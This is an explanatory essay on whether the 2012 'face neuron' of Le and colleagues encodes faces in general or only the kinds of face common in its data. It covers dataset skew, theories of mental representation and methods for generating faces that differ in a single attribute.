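# Testing whether a neuron has learned the concept "face": how activation changes with the sex, age and ethnicity of the faces shown

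## The face neuron of 2012 and what was not tested

An artificial neural network turns an image into numbers, layer by layer. A unit is any part of the network that outputs one of these numbers, which is called its activation for that image. Researchers have found units whose activation is high for pictures of faces and low for most other pictures, and have sometimes described these units as having learned the concept "face". That concept covers newborn girls as well as old men, in every part of the world, so whether the description fits depends on how the unit responds across that range. A researcher can test this by changing the apparent sex, age or ethnicity of the faces and measuring how far the activation falls.

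In a well-known early study, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) at Google and Stanford asked whether a network could learn to detect faces without being told which images contained one. Their interest was partly biological. Some neuroscientists had conjectured that the brain contains "grandmother neurons", cells that respond to one very specific class of thing. Le and colleagues argued that if a network could learn this, it would suggest that a baby could in principle learn to group faces into one class just from seeing many of them, with no supervision or reward.

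The 2012 experiment used a network with 1 billion adjustable parameters when other large networks had around 10 million, though later systems are far larger. It is still a good place to start because the paper clearly states its evidence for a learned concept.

### How the network learned and how its units were scored

The training images were 200-by-200-pixel colour frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network was an autoencoder, which learns by encoding each image and then reconstructing it from the code. Training adjusted the connections to reduce the sum of two quantities, neither of which referred to faces. The first was the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. The second, with a weight of 0.1, was a penalty on activity in the code, which favours codes where only a few groups of units are active at once.

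The network repeated the same stage three times, and each stage had three steps:

- In the filtering step of the first stage, each unit took its input from a patch of 18 by 18 pixels.
- In the pooling step, each unit combined a 5 by 5 neighbourhood of filter outputs by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so that a small shift of the pattern changed the result very little.
- The normalisation step subtracted a weighted average of the neighbouring outputs and divided by their local strength.

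Training took three days on 1,000 machines. Faces were a small part of the training data. Le and colleagues ran the face detector from the OpenCV software library on 100,000 random patches of the training images, and it flagged fewer than 3% of them.

They then tested every unit on 37,000 new images. Of these, 13,026 were faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public database of news photographs, and the other 23,974 were pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of images sorted by the object they show. To turn an activation into a decision, one needs a threshold: an image counts as "face" if the activation lies above it and as "no face" if it lies below. For each unit the researchers took the lowest and the highest activation, placed 20 equally spaced thresholds between them and kept the threshold that sorted the most images correctly. The share of correctly sorted images was the unit's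 accuracy. (They call their units neurons.)

A unit that scores well on such a test is face-selective, meaning it responds more to faces than to other images. The term does not specify which properties of the faces raise the unit's activation.

| What classified the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit before any training | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
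| Best unit after removal of detected faces from the training images | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 simple linear filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit in a network without the normalisation step | 78.5% |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

The first row is the proportion of non-faces in the test set, which is the accuracy of always answering "not a face". The best unit beat this by about 17 percentage points. Its activation tended to be above 0 for faces and below 0 for other pictures, with some overlap.

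The 72.5% matters most for what follows. Le and colleagues used an OpenCV face detector again, this time to throw out every training image in which it found a face, and trained the network afresh. The best unit then did slightly worse than a linear filter, which is little more than a comparison of each test image with one fixed patch. More than half of the original unit's lead over the constant answer had gone. So the faces in the training images did much of the work in making the unit face-selective, and it becomes reasonable to wonder whose faces they were. (The control is also a little leaky, since any face that the detector missed stayed in.)

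### Why the authors spoke of a concept

Le and colleagues based the claim on accuracy and on two visualisations, which were meant to check whether the image that most excites the unit is a face.

One method sorted the test images by activation and displayed the top 48. The other computed an ideal input, using an optimisation procedure that changes the pixel values step by step to raise the unit's activation, while holding the overall magnitude of the image fixed, until it finds no further improvement. The resulting synthetic picture does not depend on the choice of test photographs. The paper acknowledges that the top images may partly reflect noise and that the optimisation can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone. The results, in the paper's words, "confirm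 that the tested neuron indeed learns the concept of faces".

The two methods give some evidence that the unit responds to faces, since one or the other might have revealed a unit that responded instead to, say, round pale shapes on dark backgrounds. But both examine only the unit's highest activations, which are a partial guide to what it encodes. Forty-eight images are fewer than 0.4% of the test faces. The synthetic picture is a single image, and the face that activates the unit most doesn't show how much weaker the response is to other kinds of face.

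The paper's third line of evidence came closer to the kind of test needed. Le and colleagues shifted and rescaled 10 face images by computer and plotted the unit's average activation against the size of the change. For rotation in depth, where a head turns away from the camera, they used 10 sequences of turning heads from a Sheffield database. They concluded that the unit was robust to shifting, rescaling and rotation. They rightly found the rotation result interesting, because a turned head differs from a frontal one in ways that are hard to build into a network by hand.

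The design is sound because it changes one property, holds the rest fixed and measures the activation. But the researchers varied position, size and viewing angle, not sex, age or ethnicity, and the paper does not report whom the 10 faces showed. Because the responses were averaged, the curve could have looked much the same even if the unit had responded strongly to eight of the faces and hardly at all to the other two. The choice of properties may have been practical, since shifting a photograph takes one line of code, whereas making a face look twenty years older without changing anything else was far harder in 2012.

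Another study from 2012 left the same gap. In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Karpathy and Ng obtained face-selective units from YouTube thumbnails with a method based on clustering. It needed far less computing power, running on 240 processor cores where the earlier system had used 16,000. They cut 57 million small patches out of 1.4 million thumbnails and estimated that well under 0.1% of the patches contained a well-framed face. Their best unit still scored 86% on a measure that combines how many faces a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, against 77% for a linear classifier trained on labelled faces. This suggests that the earlier face unit was not a fluke of one architecture. But Coates and colleagues drew their test faces from the same database as the earlier study, and the variations they examined were again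 position and scale.

### Whose faces were in the test

Labeled Faces in the Wild contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Its makers now warn on its home page that it has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, and that many ethnicities have "very minor representation or none at all". They add that the database is too small for strong statistical conclusions about subgroups.

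Hu Han and Anil Jain of Michigan State University quantified this in 2014, using the judgements of three crowd workers for each image. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposes a standard form for documenting datasets, reproduces their count: 77.5% male and 22.5% female; 83.5% White, 8.47% Black and 8.03% Asian; 1.57% aged 20 or younger. *Facial Soft Biometrics for Recognition in the Wild* (Gonzalez-Sosa, Fierrez and colleagues, 2018), which used a single annotator and different categories, reports 78% male, 81.5% Caucasian, 4% Black and 5.5% Asian, with babies and children at less than 1% each. The two counts agree closely on the male and White majorities, but the second gives about half the share of Black people, which shows how much such labels can depend on the categories and the annotator.

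Some of the skew arises because the photographs show people whom online news sources covered. Some may also come from how the makers found the faces. They ran OpenCV's frontal-face detector over the photographs and removed the false positives by hand (*Datasheets for Datasets*), so any face the detector missed never entered the database. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) points out that any systematic error in a face detector will carry over into a benchmark built this way.

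The 81.7% accuracy pools all the faces, so a small group can fare badly without much effect on the total. A hypothetical unit could have activation above the threshold for every White man over 20 in the test set and below it for every other face and every ImageNet picture. By Han and Jain's percentages, women, non-White people and people aged 20 or younger together make up at most 40.6% of the faces, and the groups surely overlap, which lowers the share. These percentages should also hold for the test set, which used nearly the whole database. The unit would therefore misclassify at most about 5,290 of the 37,000 images, and its accuracy would be at least 85.7%.

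A detector that responded to every White adult man and to no one else would have been four percentage points more accurate than the best unit that Le and colleagues found in their comparison.

The 2012 face neuron did not necessarily favour the kinds of face most common in the test images. It misclassified about 6,770 images, but the paper does not separate missed faces from false alarms or break down the missed faces by group, so the errors may have been spread evenly. However, the same test images were used to choose the "best" unit in the network. If one unit had responded evenly to all faces and another more sharply to the most common kinds, the scoring could easily have favoured the second. Buolamwini and Gebru raise a similar doubt about a face recognition system with a reported accuracy of 97.35% on the same database. Without a breakdown by race or gender, we can't tell whether that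 figure holds for people whom the database barely represents. Later collections make such a breakdown much easier. For example, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) assembled 108,501 images with an emphasis on balance across seven race groups.

The skewed test faces could have hidden a narrow unit, but whether training produced one depends on the YouTube frames, about which very little is known. Le and colleagues describe the faces in them as diverse in position, scale and orientation but give no count of the people. More recent image collections make a skew plausible. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of a very large public set of web images, found that men were the majority (57 to 61% by one automatic classifier, over 70% by another), White people made up 50 to 60%, and people aged 20 to 39 were strongly overrepresented. These are machine estimates for a different source, and video frames from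 around 2012 could have had another mix.

The 2012 experiment leaves open whether a unit like the one it found encodes faces in general or the kind of face that was common in its training images, a question the paper does not raise. The two are very hard to tell apart on the evidence collected, because either sort of unit could separate the news photographs from the ImageNet pictures, have faces among its top 48 images, yield a face-like synthetic picture and keep its activation when the head turns. They would differ in their response to faces that were rare in the data, such as those of a six-year-old girl or a seventy-year-old Black woman.

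## What it would mean for a unit to encode "face"

To say what a face-selective unit encodes, it helps to separate four terms that are easy to run together.

- The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it applies to. The extension of "face" is all faces.
- A *subclass* is a part of that set, such as the faces of white adult men.
- *Selectivity*, as in "face-selective", is a stronger response to one kind of image than to the rest, say a mean activation of 10 for faces and 1 for houses, cars and trees.
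- *Invariance* is sameness of response while something in the image changes. If the activation stays at 10 as a head turns to the side, the unit is invariant to that rotation.

A unit can be selective without being very invariant, and vice versa. A unit that outputs 5 for every image is completely invariant but not selective. One that responds only to the faces of white adult men is still selective for faces, because its average response is higher over a mixed set of faces than over other pictures. Invariance is also specific to the property being varied, so we can't infer how the 2012 unit responds to faces of different ages from its steady response to turning heads.

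### Five hypotheses about a face-selective unit

Suppose a unit has learned from images in which most faces belonged to white men between 20 and 60. At least five hypotheses about the unit predict different patterns of activation.

| What the unit encodes | Faces of white adult men | Faces that were rare in training | Images without faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All faces alike | High | Equally high | Low |
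| (b) All faces, typical ones more strongly | High | Lower the less typical the face, but above non-faces | Low |
| (c) A subclass only | High | About as low as for non-faces | Low |
| (d) Faces, with activation also shifted by an attribute such as age | High, but varying with age | Varying with age in the same way, and above non-faces | Low |
| (e) A visual feature that usually accompanies faces | High if the feature is there | High if the feature is there, otherwise low | High if the feature is there |

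Lower activation for young girls rules out (a), but any of the other four hypotheses could be true. The size of the drop helps to distinguish (b) from (c). If the mean is 10 for white men and 1 for non-faces, a mean of 6 for girls fits the typicality hypothesis and a mean of 1 fits the subclass hypothesis, while a mean of 2.5 fits neither well.

Typicality and an attribute shift are harder to tell apart, since both leave the response to girls somewhere in the middle. The difference may show at the other end of the age range. If the typical training face was about 40 years old, typicality predicts that activation falls towards 5 and also towards 90. An attribute shift could make it fall towards 5 and keep rising towards 90. (It could also peak at 40, in which case the curve for age would not settle the matter.)

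A unit that responds to a collar and tie would be an example of (e). In news photographs these often appear below a man's face and seldom below a small girl's, so the unit would look like a detector of men's faces. But it would also respond to a headless shop dummy in a shirt and tie, and to a girl whose school uniform includes a collar and tie. More than one hypothesis can be true of the same unit, for instance if it encodes a subclass and an attribute shifts its activation within that subclass.

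### Does a weaker response rule out the concept?

The reasoning from a fall in activation to a verdict about the concept has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A unit that encodes "face" responds alike to all faces.
2. This unit responds less to the faces of group G.
3. So this unit does not encode "face".

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. We can measure whether the unit responds less to group G, but measurement can't settle whether a concept requires an even response. That requirement has some appeal, because a six-year-old's face is as much a face as her father's, but activation can vary with things other than whether the image shows a face.

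The best-known evidence against the demand for evenness comes from psychology. Eleanor Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* (1978) summarises a decade of results on how people handle everyday categories. People agree strongly about a thing's typicality, meaning how good an example it is of its category, even when they dispute the category's boundaries. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and calling a penguin "technically a bird" sounds natural, while saying the same of a robin sounds odd. Typicality affects nearly everything psychologists measure in such experiments. People confirm faster that a typical member belongs to the category, they name typical members earlier when listing the category, and children learn typical members first.

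A concept can cover all its instances even if responses to them are uneven. People respond more slowly to penguins than to some other birds, but they will still tell you that a penguin is a bird. If having a concept required responding alike to every instance, we would wrongly conclude that they lack the concept "bird".

Strictly defined concepts can produce graded responses, just as loose everyday categories like "bird" do. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tested well-defined categories such as "odd number" and "female". Participants still rated some members as better examples than others and verified the good examples faster. In a further experiment, new participants said that being an odd number was not a matter of degree, yet still gave odd numbers graded ratings. Armstrong and colleagues suggest separating a concept from the procedure people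 use to identify its instances. A graded response may come from the procedure and reveal little about the concept.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested the idea that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with other members and the fewest with other categories. For attributes that vary in amount, typical members tend to lie near the average. If a unit behaves similarly, training data skewed towards white adult men will pull its average face towards theirs, and it would respond most strongly to them even if it covered all faces. The typicality and subclass hypotheses therefore predict lower activation for the same groups, so identifying those groups does not decide between them.

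The comparison with penguins has limits, however. Rosch warned that typicality is not a theory of how the mind represents or processes categories, and that many different theories could account for it. Graded activation is therefore no sign that a unit works as people do. People may be slow to say that a penguin is a bird, but they still say yes, and that answer shows they count penguins as birds. A unit has only its activation, so anyone who explains a low activation as a typicality effect needs to say what corresponds to the person's answer. The natural candidates are a threshold on the activation or the way later layers use it. If girls' faces activate a unit no more than lamps do, neither can fill that role for that unit.

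A poor example of a category is also different from a doubtful one. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg asked 30 Princeton undergraduates in two sessions whether various things belonged to a category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their own answers between sessions. People change their minds about such borderline items up to 22% of the time, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, calls a concept vague if its category has no clearly defined boundary.

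The concept "face" probably has vague boundaries, with snowmen, skulls and cartoon animals as borderline cases. A six-year-old's face is clearly a face, but a unit could give it the same middling activation as a snowman. A single activation value does not separate membership of a category from similarity to its members, though some brain recordings have done so.

A more defensible premise is that a unit encoding "face" responds more to faces of every group than to other things, by enough for the rest of the network to tell faces from non-faces. If non-faces produce an average activation of 1, a fall from 10 for one group of faces to 6 for another proves little, but a fall to 1 counts heavily against the general concept. The unit need not catch every face, since any real unit will miss some blurred or half-hidden ones, but it should not miss one group's faces much more often than those of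 other groups when the photographs are equally clear.

### Does an even response establish it?

If the activation is the same for every group, the unit does not encode a subclass of faces defined by sex, age or ethnicity. It may still encode something broader than "face", because the test doesn't show what else activates it. A unit that encodes "head" or "person" would also respond equally to photographs of faces from every group. So would a unit that detects two dark spots above a third, since nearly everyone has eyes and a mouth.

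To find out which parts of a face a unit needs, researchers have to remove or replace them. *Use and usability*, a review by Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), describes the same method in research on frogs. Some studies reported that frogs hunt a cardboard cutout in the same way as a worm if its general shape and movement match the worm's. This suggests that frogs rely only on features the worm and cutout share. By the same reasoning, if three dots in an oval excite a unit as much as a photograph of a face does, the unit does not need skin, hair or a nose. Baker and colleagues add that this inference fails if the unnatural stimulus engages a different mechanism from the natural one, which could also happen in a network.

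Even a long series of such tests cannot show whether a unit encodes "face" or "looks like a face". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog is near. Anything that looks enough like a dog will also trigger these neurons, so one could just as well call them detectors of dog look-alikes. The problem is extreme for an image network because its input is pixel values, and a sufficiently good synthetic portrait supplies the same pixel values as a photograph. If the unit encodes "face", its response to a look-alike is a mistake, but a list of activations does not show which responses are mistakes.

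### Faces, clocks and the disjunction problem

Some face cells in the brain also respond to clocks and fruit. If a unit in a network responds to faces and to some clocks, it might represent "face" and misrepresent those clocks as faces, or it might represent "face or clock", in which case its responses to the clocks are correct.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the logician's word for an "or" statement. It affects causal theories of mental content, which hold, roughly, that a mental state is about dogs because dogs cause it. Fred Dretske developed an influential version of such a theory in 1981, using the mathematical theory of information. Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984. A fox in poor light may cause the same state that is supposed to mean "dog". A causal theory must then explain why the state means "dog" and is wrong about the fox, rather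 than meaning "dog or fox" and being right about both animals.

A unit with low activation for children's faces may represent "face" and miss the children, or it may represent "adult face" and correctly exclude them. This ambiguity matters when the training data is skewed. Calling the low activation an error assumes that the unit represents "face". Testing more photographs of children won't settle the question, because both descriptions fit any result.

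In one of several replies described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that only causes operating under normal conditions determine what a state represents. This would exclude a clock that triggers the unit in thick fog, but not one that triggers it in plain view. Fodor objected that the conditions could just as easily be part of the content, so that the state means "dog in good light". For a network, "normal" presumably means "like the training images". If those images contained hardly any children, we cannot use that standard to determine whether the unit represents faces or only adult faces.

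Another reply appeals to function. If natural selection favoured the rabbits' neurons because they helped rabbits escape from dogs, then their function is to detect dogs, and firing at a stuffed dog is a malfunction. Critics answer that neurons that detected anything resembling a dog would have saved just as many rabbits. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander countered that, of the things that look like dogs, only the dogs eat rabbits. Nicholas Agar replied that, by this reasoning, the content should be something like "predator of such and such a kind".

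In a network, training takes the place of evolution, so a unit's function depends on what training rewarded. If a network learns from images labeled "face", there is a fairly clear standard for what counts as an error. The 2012 network was trained only to reconstruct its input with few active units, so it is hard to say that the face unit's function was to detect faces.

Dretske argued that a state gets its function from the individual's own learning. If a teacher makes sure that only dogs trigger the state during training, then it is an error when anything else triggers it afterwards. Fodor replied that learning has no clear end. This objection is much weaker for artificial networks, because engineers often fix the connections on a known date. Fodor also objected that a fox shown just before the end of training would have triggered the state too, so we might equally say that the learner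 acquired "dog or fox". This objection still applies to artificial networks, since a clock shown to the network on the last day would have raised the unit's activation.

Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if foxes did not, so the state means "dog". For the unit to mean "face" on this theory, clocks would have to excite it only because faces do. But clocks and faces may excite it through the same pattern, such as a pale disc with dark marks. Breaking the link for one would then break it for the other, so the dependence would be symmetric and the theory would give no answer. The encyclopedia discusses a parallel case, two minerals sold as jade that people once could not distinguish, and reports that no solution to the disjunction problem is generally accepted.

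### What the rest of the system uses the signal for

Many researchers try to settle what a unit represents by looking at what the system does with its signal. Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels of representation in scientists' usage. The least demanding requires only that an internal state carries information about something. A stricter one requires the information to be useful for the system's goals, or to have a format that other parts of the system could read. The strictest requires that the system uses the information.

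They illustrate the difference with the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds to faces, and with people's habit of seeing faces in electrical outlets. Suppose the region responds identically to faces and outlets, although the study that supplied their example images did find differences. If carrying information is enough, the region represents "face or face-like object" and makes no mistake when it responds to an outlet. If its task is to help identify other people, it misrepresents the outlet as a face. Showing that the brain actually uses the information requires interventions. Electrical stimulation of the region produces face-like percepts, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

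Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned similar ideas into tests for artificial networks. She developed them for language models but intends her arguments to cover a wide class of networks. On her account a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
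- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property for a particular input.

Harding does not offer these as necessary and sufficient conditions, because theories of representation fill in the details differently.

One tests for information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and checking it on new inputs. Let Z be the property (face or no face) and h the activation. The information is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z in bits and H(Z|h) is what remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z|h), so H(Z) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information. Le and colleagues in effect used a very simple probe, a single threshold on each unit, but they chose the threshold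 on the same images they used for scoring.

A subclass detector also passes this test. The hypothetical unit that responds to every White man over 20 in the 2012 test images, and to nothing else, would provide at least 0.40 bits of information about "face", out of an H(Z) of about 0.94 bits for those images. That is a substantial share, even though the unit may miss up to four faces in ten.

Testing whether a network uses information about faces requires an intervention. Suppose a network counts the people in photographs. The experimenter alters its activations so that probes become less certain whether a face is present, while probes for other properties, such as whether the scene is indoors, give the same predictions as before. (Ablation, which switches a unit off entirely, is cruder.) If the network then miscounts people in family photographs but makes no errors on empty beaches, it was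 using the information. Passing a test for the presence of information does not guarantee this result. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested networks against criteria for concepts taken from Fodor, and found that the networks met several criteria but failed those related to causality.

To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter shifts the activations towards the correct answer and checks whether the output improves. If the network counts a clock as a person, and shifting the activations towards "no face" corrects the count, then the activations misrepresented the clock. If the network overlooks a child, and shifting the activations towards "face" makes it count her, then the low response to her was an error, and "face" describes what the activations represent better than "adult face" does.

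This answers the disjunction problem, but only relative to a task. If the same unit were in a system that selects adults for an age check, raising its activation for a child would make the output worse, so the low value would be correct. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that criteria tied to a task make claims about representation less general and therefore less explanatory. That seems right if one wants a single answer about what each unit represents, but there may not be one when a network uses the same unit for several tasks.

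Philosophers also disagree about whether a system misrepresents inputs that differ from those it learned from. Harding mentions such inputs as one possible source of misrepresentation, but notes that some theories would not count these cases as misrepresentation. A network that was trained on almost no images of children and then fails to detect them is arguably such a case.

A single unit may also be the wrong thing to test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria by matching a network to a simpler algorithm, and concludes that the parts that carry content are generally not individual neurons, or even sets of them. If so, a unit's low response to group G need not mean that the network lacks the information.

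Knowing how a network uses a unit does not always settle which concept the unit encodes. Scientists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls the strike at prey, but as Baker and colleagues point out, they still debate what the signal represents. Similarly, a unit that helps a network count people could encode "face", "head" or "person", and on most photographs all three would give the same count. But a count of faces would miss someone standing with her back to the camera, even though her head is visible.

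## Making face images that differ in one attribute

To test whether a neuron encodes all faces or only a subclass, a researcher needs images that differ in one attribute, such as apparent age, and in as little else as possible. If the children in the test set are laughing outdoors and the adults are solemn in front of grey walls, lower activation for the children could be due to their expressions or the background instead of their age. Expression and background are then confounds, which are properties that vary along with the one being studied.

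Face images come from four main sources, which differ in how well they control confounds and in how much they resemble ordinary photographs.

| Source | What stays constant | What may change with the attribute by accident | Loss of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | Only what the researcher selects or crops for | Hair, make-up, expression, lighting, background, image quality | None |
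| Morphs between photographs | Pose, lighting and background, if the photographs match in these | Everything else that differs between the people, and sharpness | Smoothed skin, ghostly hair |
| Three-dimensional face models | Pose, lighting, expression and background, exactly | Whatever went with the attribute among the people scanned | Usually no hair, and poor eyes and mouths |
| Generative image models | Most of the picture, approximately | Hair, beards, jewellery, expression, brightness | Little at first sight, but subtle artefacts |

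### Labelled photographs

FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo's collection of face images, is a good starting point. Most of the faces come from Flickr. The researchers labelled 7,125 randomly chosen faces, used the labels to estimate which groups appeared in each country's photographs, and then sampled some countries more heavily so that White faces would not dominate. The seven race groups are White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and at least two had to agree on a label. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the images where its predictions differed from them.

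The dataset is balanced across races, but not across combinations of race, age and gender. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, counted how many of the 86,744 training images fall into each of the 126 combinations. They found 2,972 images of White women in their twenties and 22 of Middle Eastern women over 70. Overall, people in their twenties accounted for 25,598 images and people over 70 for only 842. To study how activations differ between these groups, Krug and Stober capped each group at 640 images. The smallest groups are still small under this cap, and in a group of 22, two blurred photographs can noticeably lower the mean activation.

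More photographs would not remove the confounds. Albiero and Bowyer (2020), in *Is Face Recognition Sexist?*, looked into why face recognition is less accurate for women. Their main dataset consisted of mugshot-style pictures with frontal pose, neutral expression and controlled lighting, which is about as uniform as photographs of thousands of people get. Even so, women's hair covered more of their ears and cheeks, so less of each picture was face. The researchers blanked out the areas that rarely showed any face in the women's pictures, and paired each woman's picture with the man's picture whose visible face area overlapped most with hers. On these pairs, the system recognised two pictures of the same woman at least as well as two pictures of the same man. (It still confused different women with each other more often than different men.)

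The recognition system was unchanged and had learned from a dataset with far fewer women than men, so we could easily have blamed the training data for a difference that came from hair in the test images. We could misread a face-selective unit in the same way, since its activation might be lower for women only because less of the cheek was visible. Matching photographs can control for one or two such confounds, but each extra requirement leaves fewer photographs to use, and some of the groups are tiny to begin with.

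### Morphs and three-dimensional models

A morph blends two photographs, here one of a man and one of a woman. The software takes matching points, such as the corners of the eyes, moves each point part of the way from its position in one photograph to its position in the other, and mixes the colours in the same proportion. A point at *p* in the man's photograph and *q* in the woman's lands at (1 − *t*)*p* + *tq* in the morph, where *t* runs from 0 to 1. Ten values of *t* give a gradual series from the man's face to the woman's, which is convenient for plotting a tuning curve.

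Morphing a photograph of a man into one of a woman changes more than sex. If he has thick eyebrows and she has a narrow chin, both features change along the series. One solution is to average many photographs of men and many of women, then add the difference between the averages to a single photograph. This mostly cancels out individual quirks, but not make-up or plucked eyebrows if they are common among the women. Averaging also blurs wrinkles, which is a problem when the attribute is age. Even when both photographs are sharp, the middle of a morph tends to be smoother than its ends, so a bump or dip in activation halfway along may be caused by the change in sharpness.

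Three-dimensional morphable models give much tighter control. They summarise scans of real faces as an average shape and colouring plus a set of typical deviations, and mixing these deviations in new proportions produces new faces. The faces are rendered with computer graphics, so the experimenter chooses the positions of the camera and the light. For example, the face generator in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017) describes the illumination with 27 numbers and uses random textures as backgrounds.

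The deviations do not match attributes that people would name, according to the survey *3D Morphable Face Models* (2019), so none of them can be used to change age alone. *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018) describes a way to do this. A linear model fitted to 872 scans separates the effects of age, ethnicity, gender and their interactions from the remainder that is specific to each person. Keeping that remainder fixed makes it possible to show the same individual at 25, 45 and 65. This comes very close to changing one attribute and nothing else, but the scans cover only two ethnicities and no children.

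Most of these models lack hair, eyes and the inside of the mouth. A unit trained on photographs may therefore respond weakly to all the faces they produce, making a further fall hard to detect. The 2019 survey found a very strong bias towards white faces in all the models then available. The widely used Basel Face Model was built from scans of 200 people, and *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (2022) attributes a strong light-skin bias in estimates of facial appearance to a model built from 200 white Europeans. The newer FLAME model uses 3,800 scans, but according to *Discovering Geometric Biases in 3D Face Reconstruction* (2026), such models still often miss the fine detail that distinguishes individuals across diverse groups.

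### The transect method

The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture. A well-trained generator produces faces that pass for photographs, and a small change to the vector produces a slightly different face. To change only the age, one has to know which direction to move the vector in.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) describe a method for making face images that differ in one attribute in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They call the resulting row or grid of faces a transect, and made theirs as follows.

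1. They generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2, a public generator. Crowd workers rated each face for gender, age, skin colour, hair length, facial hair, make-up and smiling, and for how fake it looked, with five ratings per question.
2. For each attribute they fitted a linear model that predicts the ratings from the latent vector **z**. The model's score for attribute *k* is **n**ₖ·**z** + *b*ₖ, and moving **z** in the direction **n**ₖ raises that score fastest.
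3. These directions overlapped, so that shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers therefore replaced each **n**ⱼ with a direction **v**ⱼ at right angles to the **n**ₖ of every other attribute. A step of size *t* along **v**ⱼ leaves the other scores unchanged, because **n**ₖ·(**z** + *t***v**ⱼ) = **n**ₖ·**z**.
4. They took a random face, moved it to a neutral value on the attributes they wanted to vary, and stepped away from there in both directions. The main experiment used 1,000 transects of eight faces each, combining light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance.
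5. Crowd workers rated all 8,000 new faces. When they saw a man where the generator should have produced a woman, the face counted as a man's.
6. The researchers threw out faces that looked fake or fell in the ambiguous middle of the scales for gender, skin colour or hair length, which left 5,713.

The last step suits a comparison of two clear groups. To measure a tuning curve, one would keep the ambiguous faces, because they provide the points in the middle.

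Balakrishnan and colleagues used the transects to test two classifiers that guess gender from a face. On portraits of members of parliament, the test set used in *Gender Shades*, both classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. On the transects, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age affected the errors, but skin colour hardly did. The portraits included almost no light-skinned women with short hair, and this confound could make an effect of short hair look like an effect of dark skin. I would not conclude that skin colour never matters, since the study covers only two classifiers and faces from one generator.

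This method can also change attributes it was meant to hold fixed. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, but the raters had scored facial hair, so the analysis could correct for it statistically. Changing a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which the raters had not been asked about. The right angles in step 3 help hold an attribute fixed only if someone has measured it, and only as far as the linear model is accurate.

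### Newer sets of generated faces

The transects varied skin colour, which is not the same as ethnicity. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) made six versions of each of 100 random starting faces, one for each combination of sex (male or female) and ethnicity (White, Black or East Asian). They then varied the age, expression, pose or lighting of each version, which gave 10,200 faces in all. Their generator has an explicit setting for pose, and a separate relighting network changed the lighting. They also whited out everything except the head. Nine people rated each image on each attribute, and the ratings followed the intended changes in all six groups.

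In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used a larger version of this set, with 18,000 images, to study CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. They measured how much CLIP's social judgements, such as how friendly a person looks, changed when one attribute changed. Smiling affected the judgements more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. The judgements differed more between two invented people from the same group than between two versions of one person from different groups. Although CLIP's judgements are not the activation of a face unit, a test with one face per group would clearly risk mistaking a difference between individuals for a difference between groups. Hausladen and colleagues also found small differences in brightness between the groups, which the human ratings had not covered.

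More recent work also uses other image generators. *GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, 2025) combines faces from a GAN with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise, to adjust pose, lighting and expression. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edit real photographs without using a latent vector. They give each photograph to one of Google's Gemini image models, with written instructions to change only the person's apparent race and gender. From 48 photographs they made 480 pictures in ten race-gender groups.

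The edits were mostly confined to the face, with an average change of 0.141 inside it and 0.022 outside it on the same scale. Expression changed in 12.1% of the pictures, although the instructions prohibited this. The instructions allowed hair and accessories to change where the new face seemed to require it. Since the body stays the same, some pictures show a woman's face above a man's shoulders. That could lower a unit's activation for reasons unrelated to her sex, so for our purpose the picture should end at the chin. The instructions also kept age fixed, so the method would need new checks before anyone used it to change age, for example from 40 to five.

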